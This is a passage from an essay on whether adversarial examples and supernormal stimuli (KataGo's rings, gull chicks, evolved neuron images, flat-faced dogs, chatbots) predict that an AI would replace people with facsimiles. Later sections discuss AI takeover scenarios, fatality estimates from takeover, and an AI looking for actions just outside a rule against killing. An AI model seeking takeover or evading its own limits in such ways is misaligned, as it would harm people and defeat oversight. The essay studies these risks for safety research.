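But the attacker plays half the moves in those games and steers them towards the ring. Large rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so its search evidently doesn't favor them strongly. Part of the reason may be that an overrated ring can barely outscore an ordinary winning position, because a chance of winning, like a classifier's confidence, has a maximum. An AI's preference might not have a maximum.

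Others expect a capable system to correct its mistakes instead of exploiting them. Misjudging rings of stones makes a program more likely to lose, so one that was trying to win and could direct its own training would have good reason to train attackers against itself and fix the weaknesses they found. It could also treat an unusually high estimate for a strange position as a likely error. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more adversarial training would make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng's nine rounds show that this could take a lot of computation, but a superintelligence might have plenty.

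This reply works for KataGo because the rules of Go determine who has won, regardless of the network's estimate. KataGo's early passes were mistakes only under the computer rules, and would have been correct under the usual human custom. If an AI used its concept of a person as a fallible guide to something else, such as what its makers meant, it would likewise have a reason to distrust a strange object with a very high score. But if the AI's goal were the score itself, as Yudkowsky assumed in his dispute with Hibbard, it would have no error to correct. KataGo can't show what happens in that case, because its network only predicts who will win and doesn't determine what counts as winning.

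## Animals and people pursuing exaggerated stimuli

Unlike KataGo's estimates, an animal's preferences can't be checked against a set of rules. Its nervous system both recognizes parents, mates and young and makes the animal want to approach them. Animals, including people, are the only general learners in which researchers can observe preferences about their own kind. In many species, individuals respond more strongly to an exaggerated imitation, which biologists call a supernormal stimulus, than to the real thing.

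### Gull chicks and the red rod

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent then regurgitates food. Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck (1950) showed chicks a series of model heads with small alterations and found that the chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the tip, even though it hardly looked like a gull.

Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test this result statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with 31 incubator-hatched chicks of a related species. In 30 seconds, the chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times on average, about 27% more than the 17.1 times they pecked a card model of an adult's head. Another experiment, with 22 chicks, used model heads that each had one of the rod's features.

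| Object | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Red rod with all four features | 20.9 |

The gains from the four separate features add up to about 11 pecks, and the rod drew 10.5 more pecks than the ordinary head. The chicks' response was therefore much like the weighted sum in Goodfellow's account of image classifiers, with each feature adding its own amount even when the whole no longer resembled a gull.

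The effect has limits. In another group of 22 chicks, the ordinary head got 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, not a significant difference. Thinner rods also did not always draw more pecks, since chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres wide and less at rods of 1 or 12 millimetres.

*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on how animals from insects to humans respond to unfamiliar stimuli, and found two main patterns. When a change only rearranges a fixed amount of stimulation, such as shifting a tone's pitch, the response peaks close to a familiar stimulus. When a change makes the stimulation more intense, the response often keeps rising, and some new stimuli get a much stronger response than any familiar one. The same patterns appeared in learned and inherited reactions. These findings support the argument's third premise, but only for some kinds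 of change.

In an earlier experiment, Tinbergen varied the colour of the bill spot and found that gull chicks pecked most at a black spot, not a red one. He attributed this to having shown the red model more often than the others, and later adjusted the data. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) tested this explanation. Chicks preferred red when all the models were shown equally often, but when the red model was shown more often, they lost interest in it with repetition and it was no longer their favourite.

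A chick that pecks the rod also may not be mistaking it for a parent. Ross-Smith found little support for Tinbergen's idea that the rod resembles a bill seen from below, since a model of that view drew no more pecks than a head in profile. She found some evidence that the rod attracts chicks because it resembles worms and small fish, which are also thin, reddish and banded. She also describes earlier work in which chicks called to models of heads but were mostly silent with rods, even while pecking them vigorously. If chicks peck the rod because it looks like food, they are not treating it as a replacement for a parent.

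Parent birds offer clearer cases of substitution. The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli* describes birds that laid small, pale blue eggs speckled with grey but preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other species' nests, and the hosts feed the chicks. According to research Ross-Smith cites, the cuckoo chick's large, colourful mouth and intense calls stimulate the hosts more than their own chicks do, although at least one other study disputes this. The cuckoo chick is close to a facsimile in Soares's sense, because it receives care meant for the hosts' offspring, but unlike television static, it is still recognizable as a young bird.

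Some parents may not recognize individual offspring at all. *Do Adult Gulls Recognize Their Own Young?* (1987) reports that glaucous-winged gulls fed and accepted begging chicks in eight of ten trials, and concludes that the adults do not know their own chicks individually. Such gulls may treat a chick as their own almost entirely because it begs in the right place.

### Images bred to excite a neuron

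Neuroscientists have searched for the images that most excite single cells in a monkey's brain. A program cannot calculate how each pixel affects a living cell, so it cannot use gradient ascent directly. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) instead combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm. The generator makes a batch of pictures, and an electrode records how strongly the cell fires at each one. The program then recombines and mutates the lists of numbers that produced the pictures that excited the cell most, and uses the results to make the next batch.

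Carlos Ponce and colleagues (2019) used this method on cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many cells respond to faces or objects. They ran 46 experiments in six monkeys, starting from grey textures. In about half of the experiments, the best evolved picture excited the cell significantly more than the best natural picture shown alongside it, and the reverse hardly ever happened. Some of the evolved pictures resembled nothing recognizable, while others contained fragments of faces, with dark eye-like spots on a pale, rounded shape. One looked like part of a monkey's face beside a red patch, possibly the collar of another monkey in the colony.

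The generator did not force the search towards realistic pictures. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that researchers trained it to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's internal activations, and that unfamiliar settings can make it produce pictures unlike any object. The face fragments therefore probably reflect the cells' own responses, although training on photographs still biased the generator slightly towards natural images.

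Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo (2019) trained a model based on an artificial neural network to predict how cells in three monkeys' V4, an intermediate visual area, would respond to pictures. They then used gradient ascent on the model to design new pictures, which looked like swirling textures, and showed them to the monkeys. At most of the sites they targeted, the designed pictures raised activity above the highest level that any of their natural pictures had produced, typically by around 40%. Optimizing pictures using an imperfect model of the brain's responses could thus drive the real cells beyond their usual range.

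Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, asked whether cells respond more to textures or to whole objects. In each of 154 sessions with two monkeys, they ran two searches in parallel for the same recording site, one using the generator from the earlier work, which mostly makes textures, and the other using BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of objects. They counted a search as successful if the site's firing rate rose significantly.

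| Visual area | Texture searches that succeeded | Object searches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (early) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (intermediate) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal (late) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In the monkeys' late visual area, the best textures and the best objects excited the cells about equally. In artificial networks, units responded more strongly to the optimized textures than to the objects at every layer tested, including the last, which classifies the object. If this difference holds more widely, strange patterns have less of an advantage over realistic objects in the late stages of monkey vision than in image classifiers.

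The late cells still did not respond to whole objects as such. For one site, the texture search produced a brown curved surface and the object search produced a bird-like creature on grass, and both contained a similar curved edge. The site responded as strongly to the curve as to the animal, so an optimizer built only to excite it could leave out the animal, much as the written word alone could activate CLIP's pizza concept.

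These experiments maximize a cell's firing rate, not an animal's preference. The monkeys in Wang and Ponce's study only had to keep their eyes on the screen, so the study doesn't show whether they would have chosen an evolved picture over another monkey's company. An animal's choice also depends on smell, sound, memory and much else besides a few visual cells.

### Babies, portraits and pugs

People also respond to exaggerated human features. Large eyes, a high forehead, round cheeks and a small nose and mouth make a face look babyish. Melanie Glocker and colleagues (2009) altered photographs of infants to strengthen or weaken these proportions, keeping the faces within a realistic range, and showed them to 122 students. The students rated the more babyish versions as cuter and said they felt more motivated to look after those infants. Portrait artists make a similar change to adult faces.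 Marco Costa and Leonardo Corazza (2006) found that painted faces tend to have larger eyes and fuller lips than photographed ones.

Similar preferences affect how some animals care for their young. American coot chicks have orange-tipped feathers, and Bruce Lyon and colleagues (1994) trimmed the tips from some chicks. Parents preferred to feed the chicks that still had their orange tips, and those chicks grew faster and survived more often. The human study measured only what students said about photographs. It shows the direction of their preference over a narrow range, but not what face would get the highest possible rating or whether anybody would want to raise a child who had it.

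Dogs are a better guide to what people do when they have both affection and power. Breeders have given pugs and French bulldogs flat faces and large, forward-facing eyes, which many owners find endearing. Rowena Packer and colleagues (2015) measured hundreds of dogs and found that the shorter a dog's muzzle was relative to its skull, the more likely it was to have an obstructed airway. The French bulldog nevertheless became the most commonly registered breed in the United States in 2022. These dogs are living animals and their owners usually love them, but breeders have changed their bodies to suit human taste in ways that harm the dogs. This is close to Soares's prediction that an AI's weak preference for humans would be distorted, and less like the idea that the AI would replace humans with something that isn't alive.

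### Sugar without the energy

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use sweeteners to illustrate how training can produce a preference that later stops serving its original purpose. Sweet foods gave human ancestors energy, and those who liked them tended to leave more descendants. But natural selection produced a liking for the taste, not the energy. Once chemists could make sucralose, which tastes hundreds of times as sweet as sugar and provides practically no energy, people began putting it in drinks. This would have been hard to predict from watching early humans search for fruit and honey.

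Sweeteners fit the rule that picks whatever passes a threshold with the smallest drawback. A dieter who wants to limit calories will choose sucralose over sugar because it tastes sweet with fewer calories. Sweeteners are less helpful as an example of maximization, since people don't seek out the sweetest substance that exists, and a drink with too much sweetener tastes unpleasant.

The body can also tell sugar from some substitutes. Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues (2020) gave mice a choice between sugar water and artificially sweetened water. The mice drank both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water. Even mice unable to taste sweetness learned to prefer sugar, because cells in the gut detect it and signal to the brain. However, mice also learned to prefer a sugar-like molecule that their bodies could not use for energy, because it triggered the same gut cells. The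 gut signal therefore made sugar harder to replace with a substitute, but it did not tie the preference to energy.

### Company from a chatbot

Companion chatbots offer people a substitute for human company, and the evidence so far is mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching videos. The study measured how people felt soon afterwards and did not test whether they later saw less of their friends.

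A longer trial by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier at the end, depend on it more and socialize less with people. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

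Most young users appear to treat chatbots as an addition to their social lives. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% had tried an AI companion. Of those users, 80% spent more time with real friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent more time with the AI. But about a third found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with friends. Because these chatbots cannot hug anyone or share a meal, the survey is weak evidence of what people would do with a better substitute.

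People value a message less when they know a machine wrote it. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation and receive a reply. AI-written replies made them feel more heard than replies from other people, but labeling a reply as AI-written reduced this effect. Similarly, in nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people judged an AI-written reply more empathic and supportive when told that a human wrote it than when told that an AI did. Some participants also chose to wait for a human's reply rather than get an AI's immediately.

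In these studies, people would have preferred the machine's replies on wording alone, but they rated them lower when told that a machine had written them. A network that scores only the text could not do this. The label reduced the value people placed on the replies without eliminating it, and it worked only because someone told them the truth about the author, which is information that the hosts of a cuckoo chick don't get.

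### Why parents keep their children

A doll can have larger eyes and rounder cheeks than any baby. Some adults collect very lifelike baby dolls, but parents do not give up their children for dolls. This would be hard to explain if parental love were a search for whatever looks cutest.

One explanation is that human care depends on much more than the features that trigger it. A baby's face may help start the attachment, but parents come to love a particular child with whom they share a history, and they want that child to have a life of their own, which a doll cannot have. A parent who learned that someone had secretly replaced their child with a perfect copy would ask what had happened to the child. The experiments with labelled messages support this explanation, since people cared about a message's source as well as its wording. Grief supports it too, because a bereaved parent does not regard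 another, cuter baby as a replacement.

Alternatively, people may not yet have had the means to go further. Without thinking about it, parents expect many things of a child that existing dolls can't do, such as growing, answering questions and running to the door. A doll may therefore score well on cuteness but very badly on the preference as a whole. When people can make a cheaper product that satisfies a taste, as with sweeteners, many use it. When they can reshape a companion, as with dogs, many have done so even when it somewhat harmed the animal. On this view, we would expect parents to stay loyal to their children while there is no good enough substitute.

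Surveys about imaginary cases don't settle the matter. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user any experiences they liked, and thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not merely seem to do them. Felipe De Brigard (2010) instead asked students to imagine learning that their lives were already a simulation, and many preferred to stay in it. Part of the reluctance to accept a substitute may therefore be attachment to the life one already has.

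The two explanations predict different things as substitutes improve. If people care about who someone is, they should keep rejecting a known copy even when they can find no other fault with it. If they care only about a long list of features, they should object less to a known substitute as it gains the missing ones. For parents and children, the existing evidence favours the first prediction, because it is hard to see what further feature would make a parent content with the exchange. Many people already accept a chatbot for some of what friends provide, so the evidence for the first prediction is weaker for casual company, and both explanations could be true of the same person.

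### Can human values be fooled?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, suggested in 2018 that human values have adversarial examples too. He saw no reason why the parts of the brain that judge good and bad should handle unfamiliar inputs any better than machine-learning systems do. Gaziv and colleagues later showed that small changes to an image can make people see the wrong animal. Dai thought the problem with values might go beyond a few rare mistakes, and that people might judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly all around it.

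A commenter objected that a value system cannot be wrong about itself. An image classifier can mislabel a dog because there is a fact about what the picture shows, but a person's values are the standard by which the person judges everything else, so there is nothing to check them against. The commenter also doubted that strange situations would get arbitrary scores. He expected to be indifferent between two completely alien outcomes, and thought that if someone persuaded him to prefer one, it would probably be because he had learned more about the facts.

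Dai answered that people apply their values to a mental model of the world rather than directly to the physical world, and the model can be wrong. An ineffective charity, for instance, may appeal to the part of the mind that estimates how much good a donation does. This reply works well when a person has a goal beyond the feeling, as a donor who wants to help strangers does. It also covers the cuckoo's hosts if the standard is raising their own young, although the birds may have no such goal. It doesn't cover a dieter who knows what sucralose is and likes the taste. The dieter gets sweetness without whatever made it useful to their ancestors, but isn't mistaken about what they want.

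For cases where the facts are clear but people's values still lead to a strange answer, Dai distinguished values by how arbitrary they seem. Values that people learned in familiar situations or can defend after long reflection seem less arbitrary than others. A preference caused by a stray cosmic ray hitting the brain would have less authority, and Dai thought random reactions to alien situations resembled it. He hoped philosophical reasoning could help people decide how to extend their better-founded values. Someone who thinks all basic values are equally arbitrary will not accept this distinction.

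Another participant thought the comparison with image classifiers was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly as well as react. By reasoning slowly, people may notice that a quick judgement is wrong, and such reasoning has worked in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that slow reasoning and quick judgement can check each other, but said they sometimes err in the same direction, as when people look for reasons to believe what they already want to. He cited cults and conspiracy theories as cases where humans had misled others despite both, and doubted that the two would protect people against a much stronger optimizer.

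## How far the cases support a prediction about an AI's preference

Researchers have used search to raise learned scores in image classifiers, reward models, Go programs and living brains, and the results depended heavily on what limited the search.

| Case | Score | Search space | Main constraint | Result | Effect of more robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Classifier's confidence | Pixels, or patterns drawn by a formula | None beyond the encoding | Static and bold patterns | Little on digits, large on ImageNet |
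| Feature visualization | Activation inside a network | Pixels | Natural-image prior | Distorted but recognizable pictures | Recognizable features even without a prior |
| Guided diffusion | Classifier's confidence | Pictures from a generator | Learned distribution of photographs | Realistic pictures with less variety | No test |
| Reward models | Predicted human preference | Text | Starting model and a weak penalty | Clumsy summaries that stay on topic | Larger reward models delayed the decline |
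| Robust classifiers | Score for a category | Pixels | Starting picture | Animals from photographs and blurs, mostly noise from noise | More categories became recognizable |
| Language models' choices | How strongly a model prefers an input | Text or pixels | Habit of readable writing, for text only | A happy scene in words; noise that the model describes as kittens | No test |
| KataGo | Estimated chance of winning | An opponent's moves | Rules of Go | Doomed rings that KataGo overrates | New attackers still won often |
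| Gull chicks | Pecking | A few handmade models | The experimenters' imagination | A banded red rod | Does not apply |
| Monkeys' visual cells | Firing rate | Pictures from a generator | The generator's range | Textures and fragments of faces | Does not apply |
| Pugs and French bulldogs | Breeders' taste | Living dogs | Biology | Dogs that struggle to breathe | Does not apply |

Most of the unrecognizable results came from searches over pixels with few constraints to keep the picture ordinary. When a generator, a tendency toward readable writing, or biology limited the search, people could usually tell what the result was meant to be, even if it was distorted. More robust scorers often gave better results, but intensive searches still found inputs that these scorers rated too highly.

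None of these cases involves an agent choosing between people and something it could build in their place. To predict from them that an AI would choose the replacement, one has to assume that the AI ranks outcomes by how high they score on a learned concept, that it searches widely for the top score, and that something other than ordinary people would score highest. The experiments support the last assumption for many networks but are much weaker evidence for the other two.

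### Values that guide a search without being its target

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that an agent can have a value without searching for whatever scores highest on it. He imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she makes him care about doing what she would judge to be hard work, he has a reason to look for plans that fool her, and he will find more of them as he gets cleverer. He has no such reason if she makes him care about working hard itself. In that case, when his friends start talking about a video game, he expects to be distracted in his mathematics class, dislikes the prospect and makes an excuse to leave, without ever looking for the plan he would rate highest.

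Turner also sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds, a common example in alignment research. The agent starts with no plan, thinks of five changes and adopts the first that it expects to yield more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement, so it still compares plans, but only a few at a time.

The number of plans matters because the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Suppose all plans are equally good and the agent's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors. The agent will then overrate the best-looking of three plans by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of a billion by about 6. Turner adds that an agent able to think about its own thinking would avoid plans likely to fool it, since being fooled would not get it more diamonds.

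If Turner is right, fooling images are a poor model of an AI's preference, because Nguyen's program was designed to find images that the classifier overrated. The boy can still make mistakes. One reader suggested that he might learn about distraction in the brain and ask a friend to operate on him. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said the boy would have come across the bad plan without looking for it.

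Critics doubted that a powerful agent would stay like this. As in Erdil's argument about imitation, an AI facing a problem that nobody has solved may have to choose plans by its own learned estimate of their value. A developer whose agent compares a million plans may also outcompete one whose agent compares five. Reflection could change the agent too. *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* argues that competent research requires long-term goals, which give an agent a reason to merge or remove goals that apply only in some situations. For example, someone who ignored free money on Tuesdays would be annoyed about it on Wednesday and try to change. Gillen does not know how hard such inconsistencies are to remove.

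Turner accepted that many agents of the kind he described would eventually settle into maximizing a single utility function, but expected their existing values to choose the function. Soares was less hopeful in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, his response to Turner's proposal to train an AI to make diamonds by rewarding it for reaching them. He expected such training to produce a collection of related drives, such as liking things that glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. Once the AI reconciled these drives, the outcome it liked best would probably contain something other than diamond. Much would depend on how it reconciled them, as it would for a person. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might resolve it by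 caring more about distant victims, or less about nearby ones.

Turner replied that an AI with a strong preference for diamonds would reject any settlement among its drives that left diamonds out. He also expected the AI to compromise among its drives, for instance by using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples. These points help a preference that is already strong, but the preference about humans in Soares's scenario is slight. It would have little influence over the settlement unless the AI could satisfy it with almost no loss to its other drives.

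Turner also compared a person obsessed with pink diamonds to one obsessed with white diamonds. Both would fill the world with diamonds, so a small difference in values need not be a disaster. The example is less comforting for humanity, because if an AI has a slightly different idea of the best kind of person, existing people are like white diamonds owned by someone who wants pink ones.

Turner's argument therefore weakens the case for noise much more than the case for facsimiles. An agent that never looks for errors in its own scoring is unlikely to choose an object that scores well only because of such an error. It could still choose a doll or an altered human without that search, if its preference did not distinguish them from the people they replaced.

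### Searching through a model of the world

Simonyan and Nguyen could set pixels to any values they liked. An AI that acts in the world has to choose a plan, predict what the plan would bring about, and then score the prediction. If a is a plan and z is the AI's description of the resulting world, it looks for the plan with the highest

E[s(z) | a]

which is the average score over the outcomes that it thinks might follow from a.

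The plan has to be physically possible, and the AI's description of the outcome would include much that a picture leaves out, such as what an object is made of and how it behaves over time. The AI would describe a sheet of static held up to a camera as a sheet of static, not as a person, even if it produced the right pixels.

This does not rule out strange maxima, because a preference that takes z as input is still a function of many numbers, and training will have covered few of their possible combinations. Feather's metamers matched the activations that natural pictures produced deep inside a network, yet people could not recognize most of them. A superintelligence could also build many things that have never existed. Physical limits make noise-like optima less likely, especially if the AI's concept depends on how a thing behaves over years, but we don't know by how much.

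Searching through a world model also introduces prediction errors. An AI would have a reason to correct these, just as KataGo would have a reason to correct its estimates of who is winning, but it would have no such reason to correct a preference for a smiling statue over a living person.

Dolls, edited humans and simulations all pass these tests. They are physically possible, or at least nobody has shown otherwise, and a good world model would describe them correctly. Some would also take fewer resources than living people. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that leaving Earth intact would take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach, and that keeping people in shelters would take less than that. Keeping only uploads, which are working digital copies of people's brains,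 might take about a trillionth. An AI that wanted to satisfy its preference with the fewest resources might therefore choose uploads.

A facsimile need not have a body. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, suggested that an AI might measure people against an exaggerated ideal, as the gull chicks seemed to do with bills. For a language model, which learns about humans mostly from what they write, the ideal might be a mind far better than any human at producing internet text. Habryka called this example very speculative. The example resembles the dumbbells with arms because the AI would have mistaken something that accompanied people in its training data for part of what made them people.

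Television static is therefore weaker evidence for the prediction about facsimiles than the pictures with the number of turtles written on them, the flat-faced dogs and the paragraph about laughing children. In those three cases, whatever was being optimized remained recognizable, but something that mattered was missing or damaged.

### Recognizing a facsimile and minding it

Hibbard thought that an intelligent machine would never confuse a doll with his wife, and he was surely right about a superintelligence. A superintelligence would know which objects were alive, which people it had altered and which conversations came from a simulation, but how it used this knowledge would depend on its preference.

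Let k(z) be the AI's estimate of the probability that an outcome z contains actual people, and s(z) how much it likes that outcome. For a world of dolls, k(z) could be near zero while s(z) was very high. The AI would be like the dieter who knows what sucralose is and drinks it anyway. If the preference used the AI's own knowledge, for example if s(z) were k(z) multiplied by how well those people were living, a world of dolls would score near zero. The AI would also get better at rejecting dolls as it learned more.

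There is some reason to expect the second arrangement. Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that today's models learn human concepts from text before developers shape their behaviour. Natural selection could not give early humans a desire to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. A language model already has concepts such as honesty and harm when this later training starts, so the training can attach motives to them. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, and thinks that early understanding only makes the motive more likely.

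Carlsmith also compares alignment to image classification. Classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they are reliable enough for many practical uses, including on pictures unlike their training data. An AI with somewhat alien motives might likewise behave well in the situations it meets. This is a fair reply to the claim that adversarial examples make learned concepts useless. It is less reassuring about an AI with enough power to create whatever situation it likes best. He considers it extremely dangerous to depend on systems smarter than humans whose motives are alien.

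In a note to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI for which recognition would matter, because its goal refers to humanity and to what humans are trying to do, or would try to do if they were wiser. Its makers would not have to list every human value, and the AI would treat its first idea of a good life as a guess to be improved. Yudkowsky and Soares think this could work in principle but that current methods are far too crude, since the AI would still need the right notion of "humanity" and of what people are trying to do.

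Better recognition helps less with edited humans, because an AI could know exactly which memories and desires it had changed in someone and still have no fact that settles whether the result was good enough to count as that person. Whether a copy can replace a particular individual raises the same difficulty, and experiments on images do not address that question.

### Care for people who already exist

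The experiments all start with a concept and search for something that satisfies it. Paul Christiano, arguing with Soares in 2023, thought that kindness usually starts with someone who already exists. If people cared only about how cows look, he wrote, they might be better off with highly optimized cow-shaped objects. But many people also care slightly about what actual cows want. An AI with that attitude toward humans could not satisfy it by building a better human, because the new human would not be one of the people whose wishes it cared about.

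Christiano argued that a tiny amount of this care could be enough to stop an AI from killing everyone. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He expected keeping Earth livable to slow the AI down by about a month, and avoiding that delay would account for most of the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thought most societies would spend much more than that on aims as minor as treating fictional characters well. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, partly because AIs might fight one another or kill people to secure their power.

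Christiano also thought that humans were useful evidence. Humans have some kindness towards powerless strangers, even though evolution was not designed to produce it. Developers train AI systems to imitate people and to behave kindly, which seems at least as likely to produce such kindness. One example is limited evidence, but Christiano did not see how Soares could be confident that AI would be millions of times less kind than people.

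Soares answered that humans do not have this sort of kindness in a pure form. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. An agent may decline to help even when helping takes very little, because it can always spend the same small amount on something similar that it likes better. In Soares's view, an AI with a trillionth of its resources set aside for humans would spend that share on its own improved version of humans.

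Christiano replied that ordinary people ask those they are trying to help. If the creatures hated the proposed improvement, most people would try something else, and would not need a complete theory of the creatures' interests to avoid doing something as bad as killing them. Soares was thinking of subtler failures, in which the creatures agree to each step but reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. The exchange still made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them. He gave this a chance of at least one in a thousand.

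*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes other cases besides the wish-granting AI and the paradise for nematodes. In one, an AI lets humanity grow but keeps nudging its development towards the AI's own tastes. In another, an AI keeps people apart so that they cannot kill each other and gives each person a budget of wishes, but all but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives with them. Wei Dai raised the darker possibility that an AI with a trillionth part of kindness could equally have a trillionth part of enjoyment in exercising power over others.

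These examples show how many ways an AI could care about people badly, but not how likely each one is. Training does not pick motives at random, so listing more bad ways than good ones does not make the bad ones more probable. People who looked at the same considerations gave very different estimates. Greenblatt thought an AI that had taken over was about as likely as not to be kind enough to want humans alive. A commenter on his Redwood Research notes put the chance of suitable care at about 1%. The commenter expected that even if some goals about humans got into the AI's values, the result would nearly always be crude simulated humans praising the AI around the clock.

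Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would carry a 25% chance of human extinction and kill about half of living people on average. He counts people as dead if they are turned into extremely different people without informed consent, so editing humans in this way does not lower the death figure. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, but that motive could be compensation from aliens or other powerful beings who want humans to survive, so the estimate does not measure kindness alone. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves a roughly 70% chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough.

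One objection to his reasoning is that caring slightly about something does not mean giving it a slight share of one's resources. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents does not fill 1% of the basket with apples. Another commenter imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use. To spare 8 billion people, it would give up at most 8 million stars. If sparing them delayed it enough to lose one galaxy of 100 billion stars, it would kill them, even though that galaxy might be only a billionth of what it could reach.

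Greenblatt answered that by slight care he means being willing to give up that fraction, however many stars it amounts to. He finds such care natural because even people who mostly judge actions by their results would probably not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy. An AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not have such care. His argument therefore requires that an AI be willing to give up that fraction, but not that its other wishes can ever be fully satisfied. Image classifiers provide no evidence on either question.

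### Respect as a limit on action

An AI can also care for existing people by limiting what it does to them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that AI systems trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would leave existing humans alone, as it would intelligent octopuses, but it would not want to create humans if there were none.

Carlsmith describes how such motives work. Someone with a rule against lying asks whether the present action involves a lie, and refuses if it does, even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. They are not trying to minimize the total number of lies. Similarly, an AI with a rule against killing people could not make up for a death by building two dolls, or two people. The question of what best satisfies its concept of a person would not arise as it does for an AI that maximizes that concept.

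The AI would still need a learned concept to recognize which actions count as killing. If its other goals favoured using the matter in human bodies, it would have a reason to look for actions just outside the rule. It might scan people's brains before destroying their bodies, or alter them gradually with their agreement at each stage. It would then be searching for plans with misleadingly low scores for harm, whereas in the argument about facsimiles the AI searches for misleadingly high scores for humanity. Carlsmith regards this as a real difficulty, especially for an AI with many ways to take over the world. It is less serious for weaker systems, which have fewer harmful options and more to lose if they fail.

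Reflection might also remove such limits. Habryka expected "existing", "weak" and "preferences" to turn out to be confused ideas, which an AI would replace as it understood the world better. He thought he might himself end up giving beings alive now no more weight than others that could exist. Christiano answered that this was a prediction about what thoughtful humans would come to want, and that most people would doubt it.

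### How much optimization the argument needs

In notes published in 2024, Carlsmith asked how far Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile depends on extreme optimization. He thought the usual example, an AI that wants only paperclips, makes fragility look more certain than it is. Paperclips have nothing to do with human values, so even modest efforts to produce them leave little that people want. An AI with a slightly odd idea of being helpful, harmless and honest would behave well in many more situations, and it would take a more extreme search to find outcomes that fit its idea but not the human one.

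A small invented example shows how the two factors interact. Suppose that a future has to divide one unit of effort between happiness, h, and freedom, f, so that h + f = 1. People need both, and value the result at h × f, which is highest, at 0.25, when the split is even. The AI instead adds them up with fixed weights. If every split is equally likely to begin with, tilted sampling gives these average values for people:

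| AI's weights on happiness and freedom | Mild pressure, β = 0.02 | Strong pressure, β = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 and 49 | 0.164 | 0.0098 |
| 99 and 1 | 0.020 | 0.0002 |

With no pressure, the average would be 0.167. An AI with nearly even weights therefore does almost no damage under mild pressure but destroys most of the value under strong pressure. If it maximized, it would put everything into happiness and leave no freedom, even though its weights differ from even ones by only one part in fifty.

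The shape of the trade-off matters just as much. If the options lay on a circle, h² + f² = 1, each further gain in happiness would require giving up more freedom than the last. The same AI could then maximize without restraint and still keep 99.9% of the value people could have had. Nobody knows which shape is closer to the real choices about humanity's future, or whether an AI's errors would consist of wrong weights. An AI that left out freedom entirely would put everything into happiness with either shape.

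Carlsmith also doubted that intelligence has to lead to extreme optimization. An AI might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1%, or it might judge actions as well as outcomes. He did not think that having many AIs instead of one would obviously help. If one wanted paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, dividing the universe among them would still fill it with things people don't value.

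By 2025, Carlsmith was willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI pursuing long-term goals hard enough would produce a worthless world if those goals were not exactly right. He answered that developers should avoid building such an AI and aim for systems that follow instructions safely. He left the conditional prediction unchallenged but denied that the kind of system Soares and Yudkowsky describe is the only advanced AI companies could build.

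### Which kinds of robustness matter

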